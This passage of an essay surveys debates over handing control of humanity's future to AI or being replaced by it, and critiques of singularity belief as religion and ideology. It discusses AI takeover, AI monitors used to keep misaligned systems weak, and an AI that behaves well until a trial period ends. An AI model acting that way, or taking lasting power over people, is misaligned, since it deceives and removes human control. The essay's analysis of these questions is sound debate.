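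In most of these cases, the person already had an aim but lacked a way to carry it out. Ann, for example, knew what she wanted to say. Merging with a machine can therefore give people more control over themselves, and critics who say it must reduce that control are wrong. The troubling cases in Sharma and colleagues' study differ because the machine helped decide what the person would want, believe or say. A speech implant that finished its user's sentences would fall somewhere between these two kinds of case.

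The benefits to patients are weaker evidence for Musk's larger promise, because Ann's implant doesn't have to keep her in charge of anything more intelligent than she is. A healthy person who merged would gain less than Ann did but depend just as much on the maker. Even among patients, the more an implant helps someone, the more power its maker has over them. Leggett said she would have done anything to keep her implant, so a company that wanted to exploit her could have asked for almost anything.

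## Proposals to hand control to AI or to be replaced by it

People who doubt that merging would keep humans in charge can still hope for a good future if they think humans do not need to be in charge. Some propose handover, in which people deliberately give AI the final say over humanity's future and live on under its direction. Others accept or even welcome succession, in which AI replaces humanity.

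Critics often conflate proposals to hand control to AI with proposals to let AI replace humans. The blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes them in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover", summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. He describes successionism as the view that AI should rule the Earth after humans even if it overrides human interests, and he thinks almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverists still put human interests first, but believe that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible.

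### Children, successors and bootloaders

Moravec made succession sound friendly by calling intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". Parents expect their children to outlive them and run the world differently, and few see this as a defeat. On this view, if machines carry on human culture, people could see them the same way and retire in peace.

Succession differs from ordinary inheritance, despite the comparison, because a human generation's children normally outlive it, while under succession nobody's children inherit anything. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), written shortly before his daughter's birth, the writer Jack Despain Zhou also appeals to parenthood, but he uses it to argue against succession. He says that parents are right to put their children first and that humans are right to put people first. The machines might also turn out not to be conscious, in which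 case human culture would continue with nobody to enjoy it.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a view like Moravec's. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page argued with Musk at a party, defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and called Musk "speciesist" for favouring humans. Teslo (2026) writes in *Handing over humanity* that Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism. These are other people's accounts of Page's views, which may have changed since.

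Musk seems to have changed his mind about humans serving only to bring about AI. In 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, though he thought this increasingly probable. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system and then has nothing left to do. On October 5, 2026, Musk used the same image approvingly, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

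*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some reactions to Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, thought Musk was describing a successor species.

The post does not quite go that far, since a bootloader can stay on the computer after it has done its job. Some of Musk's other remarks sound more like handing over control. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that he recently repeated his old prediction that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors", but has also backed brain technology as a way for humans to keep an advantage. It is hard to see how both could be true, because humans in the position of pets would have no advantage over superintelligence.

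The essayist Ginevra Davis is more explicit, proposing in "The Silicon Man", which Teslo quotes, that creating a successor might be what humans are for. She writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Teslo thinks few people agree, though she has overheard some say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Those who say this would still need to explain what makes the replacement better. Any standard they used would be a human one, and the successors would have no obligation to keep it.

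### The case for handover

Handing control to AI has more supporters than being replaced by it, partly because it promises that people will live well. Supporters often start with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less or not at all once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills reports that they extend this argument to other decisions, claiming that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical when AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. Alexander likewise treats government as a service that people may automate.

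The case for handing control to AI is persuasive for services whose purpose nearly everyone agrees on, such as flood warnings. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and engineers can compare cars by deaths per mile. Governments can't be compared this way, because citizens disagree about what governments should achieve. A machine might be better than any minister at reducing unemployment and still have no special authority on how much unemployment is worth accepting to protect a forest.

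Alexander sets out five possible arrangements. The usual meanings of their names suggest that people would keep quite different powers under each:

| Arrangement | What the name refers to | What people might still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army later overthrew governments in the name of his principles | Anything the guardian does not block |
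| President Claude | An elected head of government, and Anthropic's chatbot | Who holds the office, if elections continue |
| Parliament of Angels | A law-making assembly with perfectly good members | Who sits in it, if people choose the members |
| Night Watchman | A state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud | Nearly everything else |
| God | A ruler with unlimited power | Whatever the ruler leaves to them |

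How much an AI does and whether people can dismiss it are separate matters. An AI night watchman would leave people to run most of their own affairs, but if it controlled every weapon, they could never get rid of it. An AI president would do far more but could lose the next election. If people really could vote it out, they would keep the final say, so the arrangement would not hand control to AI.

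Teslo reads Alexander as favouring the fifth arrangement. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit".

The argument depends largely on the assumption that the AI would be wise and good without limit. Such an AI would by definition produce better results than people could, so nobody could object to them. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was so benevolent. They would be judging a mind far more capable than their own, much as Wiener's Roman had to judge his Greek slave, and a mistake could be permanent.

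Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handing control to AI. It is a plan to delay superintelligence by ten years, and Alexander says he helped to lay it out. According to Torres, the plan ends with people willingly giving all power to "virtuous" superintelligences. Governments would therefore take unusually firm control over the development of AI, then use it to hand power to AI permanently.

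A popular picture of life under AI control comes from the Culture novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, in which benevolent AI "Minds" run a civilisation without scarcity and humans live well in their care. Parekh notes that Musk calls the novels the best picture of a future with AI, and that Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future.

### Whose consent, and whose aims

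Teslo's main objection is about self-determination. In a handover, she writes, people would become comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She finds it difficult to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. Pettit's account of freedom supports her, because he holds that people are unfree under any ruler they cannot control, however kind.

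Torres thinks supporters have not worked out how the transition would happen. Torres writes that of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive, approximately 8.3 billion do not want superintelligence to take over. The second figure is rhetorical, but the difficulty is real. Even if 90 percent approved a handover, 830 million people would not, and some of them might fight. Supporters could answer that people will change their minds once they understand what is being offered, but Torres finds this highly dubious.

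Zhou objects that humanity has no single set of aims to hand over, even if it were willing. He rejects the idea of a "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He sees each person, group and AI as a coalition of wills struggling for control, often productively. He argues that a permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

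An old puzzle about voting supports part of this. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a group can lack a consistent preference even when every member has one. Suppose three people rank three plans for the future:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Settle space | Preserve the Earth | Redesign humans |
| Ben | Preserve the Earth | Redesign humans | Settle space |
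| Chloe | Redesign humans | Settle space | Preserve the Earth |

Two of the three prefer settling space to preserving the Earth, two prefer preserving the Earth to redesigning humans, and two prefer redesigning humans to settling space. Whichever plan an AI carried out, a majority would have preferred a specific alternative. A more intelligent AI would not help, because the group has no hidden preference for it to find.

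Human governments have the same problem, so it doesn't show that they are wiser. But elections make each answer provisional, because people who lose can try to change minds before the next vote. Alexander's supporters could reply that a good AI would leave room for disagreement, perhaps by letting different communities live in different ways. That would satisfy many people, though the AI would still decide how much freedom each community had and what happened when one wanted something that affected the others.

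Zhou also thinks people who seek power put their own interests first, even when they offer to rule on everybody's behalf, and he expects no good outcome when anyone takes absolute power. This is a stronger objection to the people who would build an AI ruler than to the AI itself. Designers might in principle make a machine that does not seek power, but they would first have to resist building one that served their own interests.

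### What the companies and their staff say

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies publicly opposed handing control to AI. Altman told an interviewer that a cure for cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be a terrible sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

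Their apparent target was Anthropic. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus in favour of safely handing authority to superintelligent systems. She also reported that a company slide, several years old, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

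Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. A longer account of his post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), says he believes the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI.

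Anthropic's chief distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automated just as much. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports the denial alongside his earlier remarks. In February he had said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans.

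Most of these remarks fit Amodei's distinction. According to Mills, the prediction about leaders concerned university research, where an AI might direct the work as a professor now directs graduate students. She also quotes him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The economy he sketched in *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which AI systems decide what to reward in humans, is harder to call a task, because deciding how to distribute a society's resources is largely governing it. Amodei offered the idea as one possibility among several.

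Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh names Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff", though expecting one does not mean wanting one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, sides with Amodei and finds the disavowal consistent with his other public statements. He doubts that the 2023 slide had full corporate approval.

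Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for that. This criticism does not depend on what Amodei privately believes, since he could sincerely oppose rule by AI and still be helping to bring it about.

Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and that it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The Straits Times reports that he did not say where the limits should be, and that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September.

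OpenAI's staff also hold a range of views. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay based on a Harvard lecture, gives Ball's own opinion, not the company's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said insiders agree on this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, disavows the consensus Ball describes. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon finds it easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but thinks organisations keep giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals, because doing so has brought them success.

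### How many insiders agree

Nobody has published a reliable count of people who hold some version of handoverism. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies does, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Her estimate, written after three weeks in San Francisco, is an impression from conversations, not a survey result. Parekh and Williams both repeat the figure, but this adds no evidence for it.

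She opens with one such conversation, with an unnamed man who builds AI at a large company. He told her that he did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, which he thought nobody could now stop. He considered such rule much better than everyone dying. Readers cannot check this account, and one man's view is weak evidence of what his colleagues think. The Axios report also needs caution because its sources are anonymous, and Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" largely signals a line that OpenAI often promotes. Axios told Newsweek, Castro's outlet, that it stood by the story.

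If Teslo's acquaintance and Ball's insiders are typical, however, much of the support for handover depends on the belief that nobody can prevent superintelligence. If they were shown a workable way to stop or delay it, they would lose their reason for accepting rule by AI, but Alexander's reason would remain.

### Whether opponents have another plan

Mowshowitz dislikes handover too, but he thinks most of its opponents have nothing better to offer. In his view, every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He describes the AI companies' approach as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks they know that people don't want a handover, have no better solution, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will find one.

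The competition that makes it hard to hold back AI development could also weaken human control over AI in daily use. If one company lets its AI act immediately while another waits a day for people to approve each decision, the second company may have to stop requiring approval or lose customers.

Mowshowitz describes a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, to use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent of its type but objects that it mostly amounts to improving existing methods and hoping for the best. The plan would also require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Even if the plan worked, people would depend on the monitoring systems and might not be able to tell if those failed.

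OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, appeared on November 30 under the names of Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman. It gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles: "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before progress beyond each capability threshold. He considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

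That may be too harsh, because requiring proof at each threshold could stop a project that failed to supply it. But an evolving limit holds only if whoever revises it stays firm. A limit set relative to human abilities would also rise if people became more capable, so anyone who counted implants and AI assistants as part of a person could use merging with AI to justify more powerful machines.

Mowshowitz's challenge is strongest against people who want both to build superintelligence and to keep control of it. It does not refute Teslo or Zhou, who can reply that the lack of a stable plan is a good reason not to build it. Alexander rejects that reply. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres quotes, he writes that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". His critics would say that "childhood"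 better describes life under a godlike AI that makes the important decisions for people's own good.

### A transfer that nobody can undo

An AI that takes office after a free vote has been given power, unlike one that escapes from its makers and takes power by force, but many cases fall in between. If the directors of an AI company told their system to arrange the world as it saw fit, they would be giving power away willingly, but everyone else would see it as a seizure. Alexander's prompt is short enough for one person to type. AI systems could also acquire most of the world's property through individually legal and voluntary purchases, without anyone having agreed to the total. This would resemble gradual disempowerment more than a handover.

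A voluntary transfer of control to AI needs the informed agreement of the people whose power it gives away. If they all agreed, they would clearly be exercising control over development on the day they voted. It is less clear whether they could make that decision permanent and still call the result human control.

Most irreversible choices are exercises of control. A patient who agrees to an amputation cannot get the leg back, but she can still make decisions about the rest of her life. A permanent handover of control to AI would take away the power to make later decisions. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a similar case, a person who sells himself into slavery. Mill thought society should not enforce such a contract, because the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free".

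The best answer to Mill is the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them not to untie him, whatever he said later. He bound himself to protect his own aims from a temptation he could foresee. Humanity might likewise have reason to bind itself, because if people could take power back from a benevolent AI, so could a dictator who captured the controls. A permanent arrangement would rule that out.

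But Ulysses knew exactly what he was resisting, he bound only himself, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed the island. A permanent handover would bind people born centuries later who never had a vote.

A trial period would reduce the risk of choosing badly. If people were 95 percent sure that an AI was benevolent, a permanent handover would carry a 5 percent chance of a bad ruler forever. If a ten-year trial exposed four out of five bad rulers, and people could then dismiss them, the chance would fall to 1 percent. The trial would miss the AIs people should fear most, which are those clever enough to behave well until it ended.

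The right to end the trial would also have to remain usable. After ten years of good government by AI, few people might remember how to run a power grid or a tax office, and the AI might control the police. A truly benevolent AI might still step down if voters asked it to. Zhou hopes that if people write forcefully enough about what they want, a machine that someone has given power over humanity's story will "hand the pen right back". Humans would then regain control because the machine allowed it, so the machine would have held the final decision until that point.

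## The story as religion, ideology and sales pitch

Scott Alexander named his most extreme form of AI rule "God", and both admirers and critics of superintelligence often describe it in religious words. Some scholars think this language is more than a figure of speech. They study the singularity as a story, asking why people tell it and who gains when others believe it.

### A heaven without God

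The historian David Noble traced the hope behind the story back more than a thousand years. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he argued that early Christian thinkers saw practical crafts as part of life after Adam's fall, with no power to save anyone. Around the ninth century, some monks began to believe that these crafts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Noble followed this idea through Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to the builders of nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. He thought the idea did harm because engineers who dream of escaping the human condition pay less attention to what people need.

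Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more specific comparison. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. Believers felt alienated in the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies so that they could live in it. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds the same pattern in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil:

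| | Ancient apocalyptic belief | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| What will put it right, and soon | God | Evolution and technology |
| The new world | A heavenly kingdom | Cyberspace |
| The new body | Glorified, like an angel's | Software that runs on any machine |
| The dead | Rise again | Return as simulations |

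People now use "apocalyptic" mainly to describe the end of the world. In an extract ThePrint published from a later book, Geraci explains that ancient believers saw the end as only the prelude to a better world.

The parallel fits uploading better than implants. Geraci notes that Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who writes in the same genre, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Musk's version of merger is much closer to Warwick's than to the Book of Revelation.

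The stories also differ over control. Ancient believers did not expect or need to run the new world, because they trusted God to run it well. Supporters of handover ask people to trust an AI in much the same way. In Kurzweil's version, the saved become part of the power that saves them, so they don't need to trust anyone else.

Geraci's fieldwork gives a more modest picture than his table of parallels might suggest. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In his survey of robot hobbyists, 30 percent had read at least one book of this kind. He recruited them partly through a robotics website, so they were probably keener than most, and people can read such a book without believing it. He also spent several years in Second Life, an online world whose users design their own surroundings.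 In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, he said that many users saw it as a chance to rebuild the world in a better image. Christians built churches there, and transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, built cyberpunk utopias.

In the same interview he conceded that a scholar of religion may see religion everywhere. He also found that religion can shape robotics without any promise of heaven. In Japan, where Shinto finds spiritual power in natural and manufactured objects, priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots.

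A belief can have religious roots, as Noble and Geraci argue this one does, and still be true. Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion while looking for God's geometry in the heavens. Geraci accepts that such beliefs can be true, and says the religious influence matters whether or not the predictions are accurate. But the roots of a belief do affect how much weight to give its believers. If technology executives would predict the singularity whether or not it was coming, their predictions are not evidence that it is, and outsiders should judge by the machines instead.

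### An engineer and a church object

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the belief from inside the industry in his essay "One Half a Manifesto" (2000). He called it "cybernetic totalism", the view that people and everything else are fundamentally patterns of information. His technical objection was that faster chips would not produce a superintelligence, because large programs remained brittle and hard to manage even as hardware improved. That objection is much less convincing now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them.

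Lanier also feared that the belief could become as influential as Freud's or Marx's ideas, or more so, because programmers might build it into the software that runs society. For example, a lender who thinks of people as data may see no reason to let an applicant explain herself. People would lose some control over their lives because of what programmers believed, even if no superintelligence ever arrived.

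The Vatican objects that the religion is a false one. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, warns that people who look to AI for meaning or fulfilment may be putting something they made in the place of God, which it calls idolatry. It adds that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak. In the Vatican's view, people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity and becoming enslaved to their own work.

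People who don't share the Vatican's faith have little reason to worry about idolatry, but its note also makes points that don't depend on theology. The Vatican is concerned that a few powerful companies control the main uses of AI, and it insists that people who use AI to make decisions remain responsible for those decisions. That includes the minister who signs orders she cannot understand.

### How each hope turns into a fear

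Stories about intelligent machines are far older than computers, and they tend to promise and threaten the same few things. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | What people want | Fear | What they dread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Much longer lives | Inhumanity | Losing their identity |
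| Ease | A life free of work | Obsolescence | Becoming redundant |
| Gratification | Machines that fulfil their desires | Alienation | Becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance | Power over others | Uprising | Machines that turn against them |

Whether people see the hope or the fear in each pair depends on who they expect to be in control. Someone who expects to direct the machines looks forward to a life of ease, while someone who expects other people or the machines themselves to be in charge sees a threat to their livelihood. Cave and Dihal cite Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots built to serve people and keep them from harm provide the ease they promised but forbid anything risky, and nobody can tell them to stop.

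Dihal argues in a lecture that this reversal comes from the hopes themselves, because the humanlike qualities a machine needs to fulfil them would also let it refuse. Wiener's argument about the intelligent slave is similar and has the same weakness, since a capable machine might not want to refuse.

The singularity story contains most of these hopes, including immortality through uploading and a life of ease once machines do all the work. Without the claim that humans will stay in control, the same story would be a list of fears. This helps explain why its tellers keep that claim even though the arguments for it are the weakest part of the story.

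The last pair differs from the rest because power over other people is a hope only for those who get it. A ruler with an army of obedient robots has the control that turns fear into hope, but the ruler's subjects do not. Whether listeners find a story about AI hopeful can therefore depend on which character they expect to be.

The survey shows what writers have imagined, mostly in English-speaking countries, and is not evidence of what machines will do. But Cave and Dihal argue that such stories affect how people develop, use and regulate AI, even when the stories have little to do with the real technology.

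### The TESCREAL argument

A harsher school of critics sees the story as an ideology with an ugly past. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres set out this view in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements:

- **Transhumanism** wants to use technology to overcome human limits.
- **Extropianism** wants to settle space and create many kinds of posthuman minds.
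- **Singularitarianism** expects people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, is close to extropianism.
- **Rationalism** is a community that tries to improve how people reason and decide.
- **Effective altruism** uses evidence to look for the ways of doing the most good.
- **Longtermism** holds that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

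Gebru and Torres argue that the effort to build AGI has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that transhumanism, which eugenicists first developed, connects the two. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and led Britain's Eugenics Society. In the 1990s, genetic engineering revived the hope of improving people, this time within a single generation.

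This ancestry proves little by itself. Several early campaigners for birth control were also eugenicists, and few people now reject contraception for that reason. But Gebru and Torres also say the old attitudes survive. They cite remarks by leading figures, the movements' emphasis on IQ, and support for Charles Murray, a political scientist widely criticised for his claims about race and intelligence. This is a better argument, though remarks by prominent people do not show how common such views are among the movements' other members.

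Separately from their historical argument, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system with a defined job, but nobody can design adequate tests for one that is supposed to do everything. They therefore want researchers to build systems with limited, well-defined tasks. That would make machines easier to control but would also mean giving up most of what the singularity story promises.

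The best-known reply is that the bundle joins people who disagree about nearly everything. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people will die if AI is delayed. Brennan accepts that they share premises, such as that AI is among the most important technologies for the future, but points out that Republicans and Democrats also share premises, including that voters should choose their leaders. A visitor from the Middle Ages would benefit from a name for those premises, but would be badly misled if told that the two parties were one.

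Brennan adds that Torres often treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. In Brennan's view, the main disagreement is about facts, because people who expect AI to kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh defend futurism from a left-wing position. In an article they discuss on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they argue that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, applies the critics' method to the critics themselves, tracing their talk of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming paradise, to Christian and political debates of the early twentieth century.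 If religious roots discredited an argument, they would discredit the critics' argument too.

These replies undermine the acronym more than the worry behind it. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether to build superintelligence, but neither holds elected office, and for years people like them have set the terms of the debate.

### Who would be saved

Torres has since applied the argument to Altman. On May 1, 2026, Altman tweeted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, "not entities to replace them". In *The Nation* in July, Torres contrasts the tweet with "The Merge", in which Altman predicted that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. Torres expects the rich to keep the digital afterlife for themselves, and cites the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who thinks billionaires see uploading as an escape from a world they are ruining.

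Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, also by Torres, goes further. It argues that uploaded people would be a new species, so even a successful merger would mean human extinction, and it calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist".

That charge holds only if merging means uploading. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, but he called this the "full-on-crazy version". "The Merge" also counts close friendship with a chatbot as merging, and in 2025 he expected many people to go on living much as before. The charge also assumes that an uploaded person would no longer be human, which Kurzweil would deny.

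A better question is who would get to merge with AI. AI companies offer free chatbots to almost anyone, which counts against the idea that they want to keep the technology for themselves. But an uploaded mind would need a computer for as long as it lived, and nobody has explained who would pay to run eight billion uploaded minds.

The science journalist Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, calls the wider belief an ideology of technological salvation. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) covers plans for space colonies as well as AI. In Truthdig's interview *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, he says the belief mixes science fiction with Christian apocalyptic ideas. He argues that billionaires like it because it excuses what they already want to do and lets each of them be "the hero of the story of humanity". He objects to rule by engineers because voters cannot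 hold them to account, and because people who can solve one kind of hard problem tend to think they can solve every kind.

In *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, Becker warns against dismissing the billionaires' visions as deliberate distractions, since these visions are central to how they see the world. The political scientist Henry Farrell agrees. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), a review of Becker's book, he writes that most people in this community are neither stupid nor unusually hypocritical.

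Farrell even suggests that the fantasy may have been useful, because the hope of eternal life may have persuaded people to pay for AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative. He compares this to the sociologist Max Weber's argument that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to work and save, and so helped to create the modern economy.

Becker's technical case has held up less well than his political one. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* describes how he asked ChatGPT which structures people could see from Spain, and it listed the Eiffel Tower and skyscrapers in Dubai. He took such mistakes as a sign that the technology lacked real understanding. AI systems have since proved hundreds of new theorems, so their mistakes are weak grounds for ruling out superintelligence. His complaint about accountability, however, becomes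 more pressing as these systems improve.

### The workers behind the machine

Oscar Wilde proposed "mechanical slavery", in which machines would take the place of slaves and nobody would be harmed. Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora argue in *Surrogate Humanity* (2019) that the dream of the perfect servant preserves the relationship between master and slave. In *Disenchanting Technoliberalism*, a review of the book, Schnepf (2021) explains that "technoliberalism" is the belief that technology will free everyone from work and so do away with racial and other social differences. A "surrogate" is someone or something whose lack of freedom makes another person's freedom possible. Atanasoski and Vora take the idea of the surrogate from Saidiya Hartman's work on American slavery, and argue that engineers now design robots to fill the same role.

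Atanasoski and Vora also argue that machines often appear to do work that people are doing out of sight. One of their examples is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people small sums for tasks that computers do badly. It is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. In *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot*, they write that designers hide labour to create "the effect of machine autonomy".

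Chatbots also rely on hidden workers. In 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train its software to detect them. Gebru told TIME that many people want to imagine the machine is sentient and no humans are involved, and that this is "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on".

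A strike works when people can see that they depend on the strikers. If customers and politicians think a machine did the work, the people who did it lose much of their bargaining power long before a machine replaces them. Hidden workers do not disprove the claim that machines will one day do all the work. Companies may need fewer of them as models improve, and the Kenyan workers' labels helped to automate the job they were doing.

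The racial part of the argument is harder to test. Schnepf is impressed that the idea of the surrogate explains everything from kitchen robots to military drones, but an idea that fits every case may not rule anything out. A dishwasher also seems to free its owner without making anyone else less free, if the people who built it were decently paid.

### Whether the story sells

The most cynical account of the singularity story is that it makes money. A company that might build the last invention people ever need can ask investors for almost any sum, and a government that thinks the technology is unstoppable may not try to regulate it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, mocks the "measly price" of seven trillion dollars that Altman reportedly put on reaching AGI. An essay in Scientific American describes TESCREAL as a theological programme for enriching its high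 priests.

Much of the evidence is correlational. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan notes that several billionaires who believe in some version of the singularity have grown close to Trump, who has boosted investment in AI and slashed regulation of it. But Trump also wants to stay ahead of China and has other reasons to please rich supporters, so he might have done the same even if none of them believed in the singularity.

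Geraci describes how Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill in 2003. Kurzweil told it that humans are the species that seeks to extend its own horizons. Congress then doubled its spending on nanotechnology, which Geraci attributes to advocacy by Kurzweil and others. But the same story also added to the government's concerns, and the final law included worries about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines.

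American policy on computer chips is a stronger counterexample. Farrell reports, based on private conversations, that prominent members of the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself soon. He says this was the main reason they stopped China, one of the industry's largest markets, from buying the most advanced chips.

To settle the matter, researchers would need comparisons that nobody seems to have made:

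- **Money.** Do companies that promise superintelligence raise more than similar companies with similar products that do not? Would investors shown two versions of the same pitch pay more for the one that mentions it?
- **Regulation.** Do legislators who believe the story vote for weaker rules than colleagues from the same party and the same kind of district? Do they give inevitability as their reason?

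A related charge is that talk of distant catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, reported in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about that, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The experiments measured what ordinary people thought soon after reading, so they do not show how lobbyists or legislators divide their time.

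Many believers warn against their own products, which is the hardest fact to explain on the cynical account. Altman has said that the bad case is "lights out for all of us", and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for help in slowing down. A company that wanted only to sell would be unlikely to say that its product might kill its customers. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes were dangerous.

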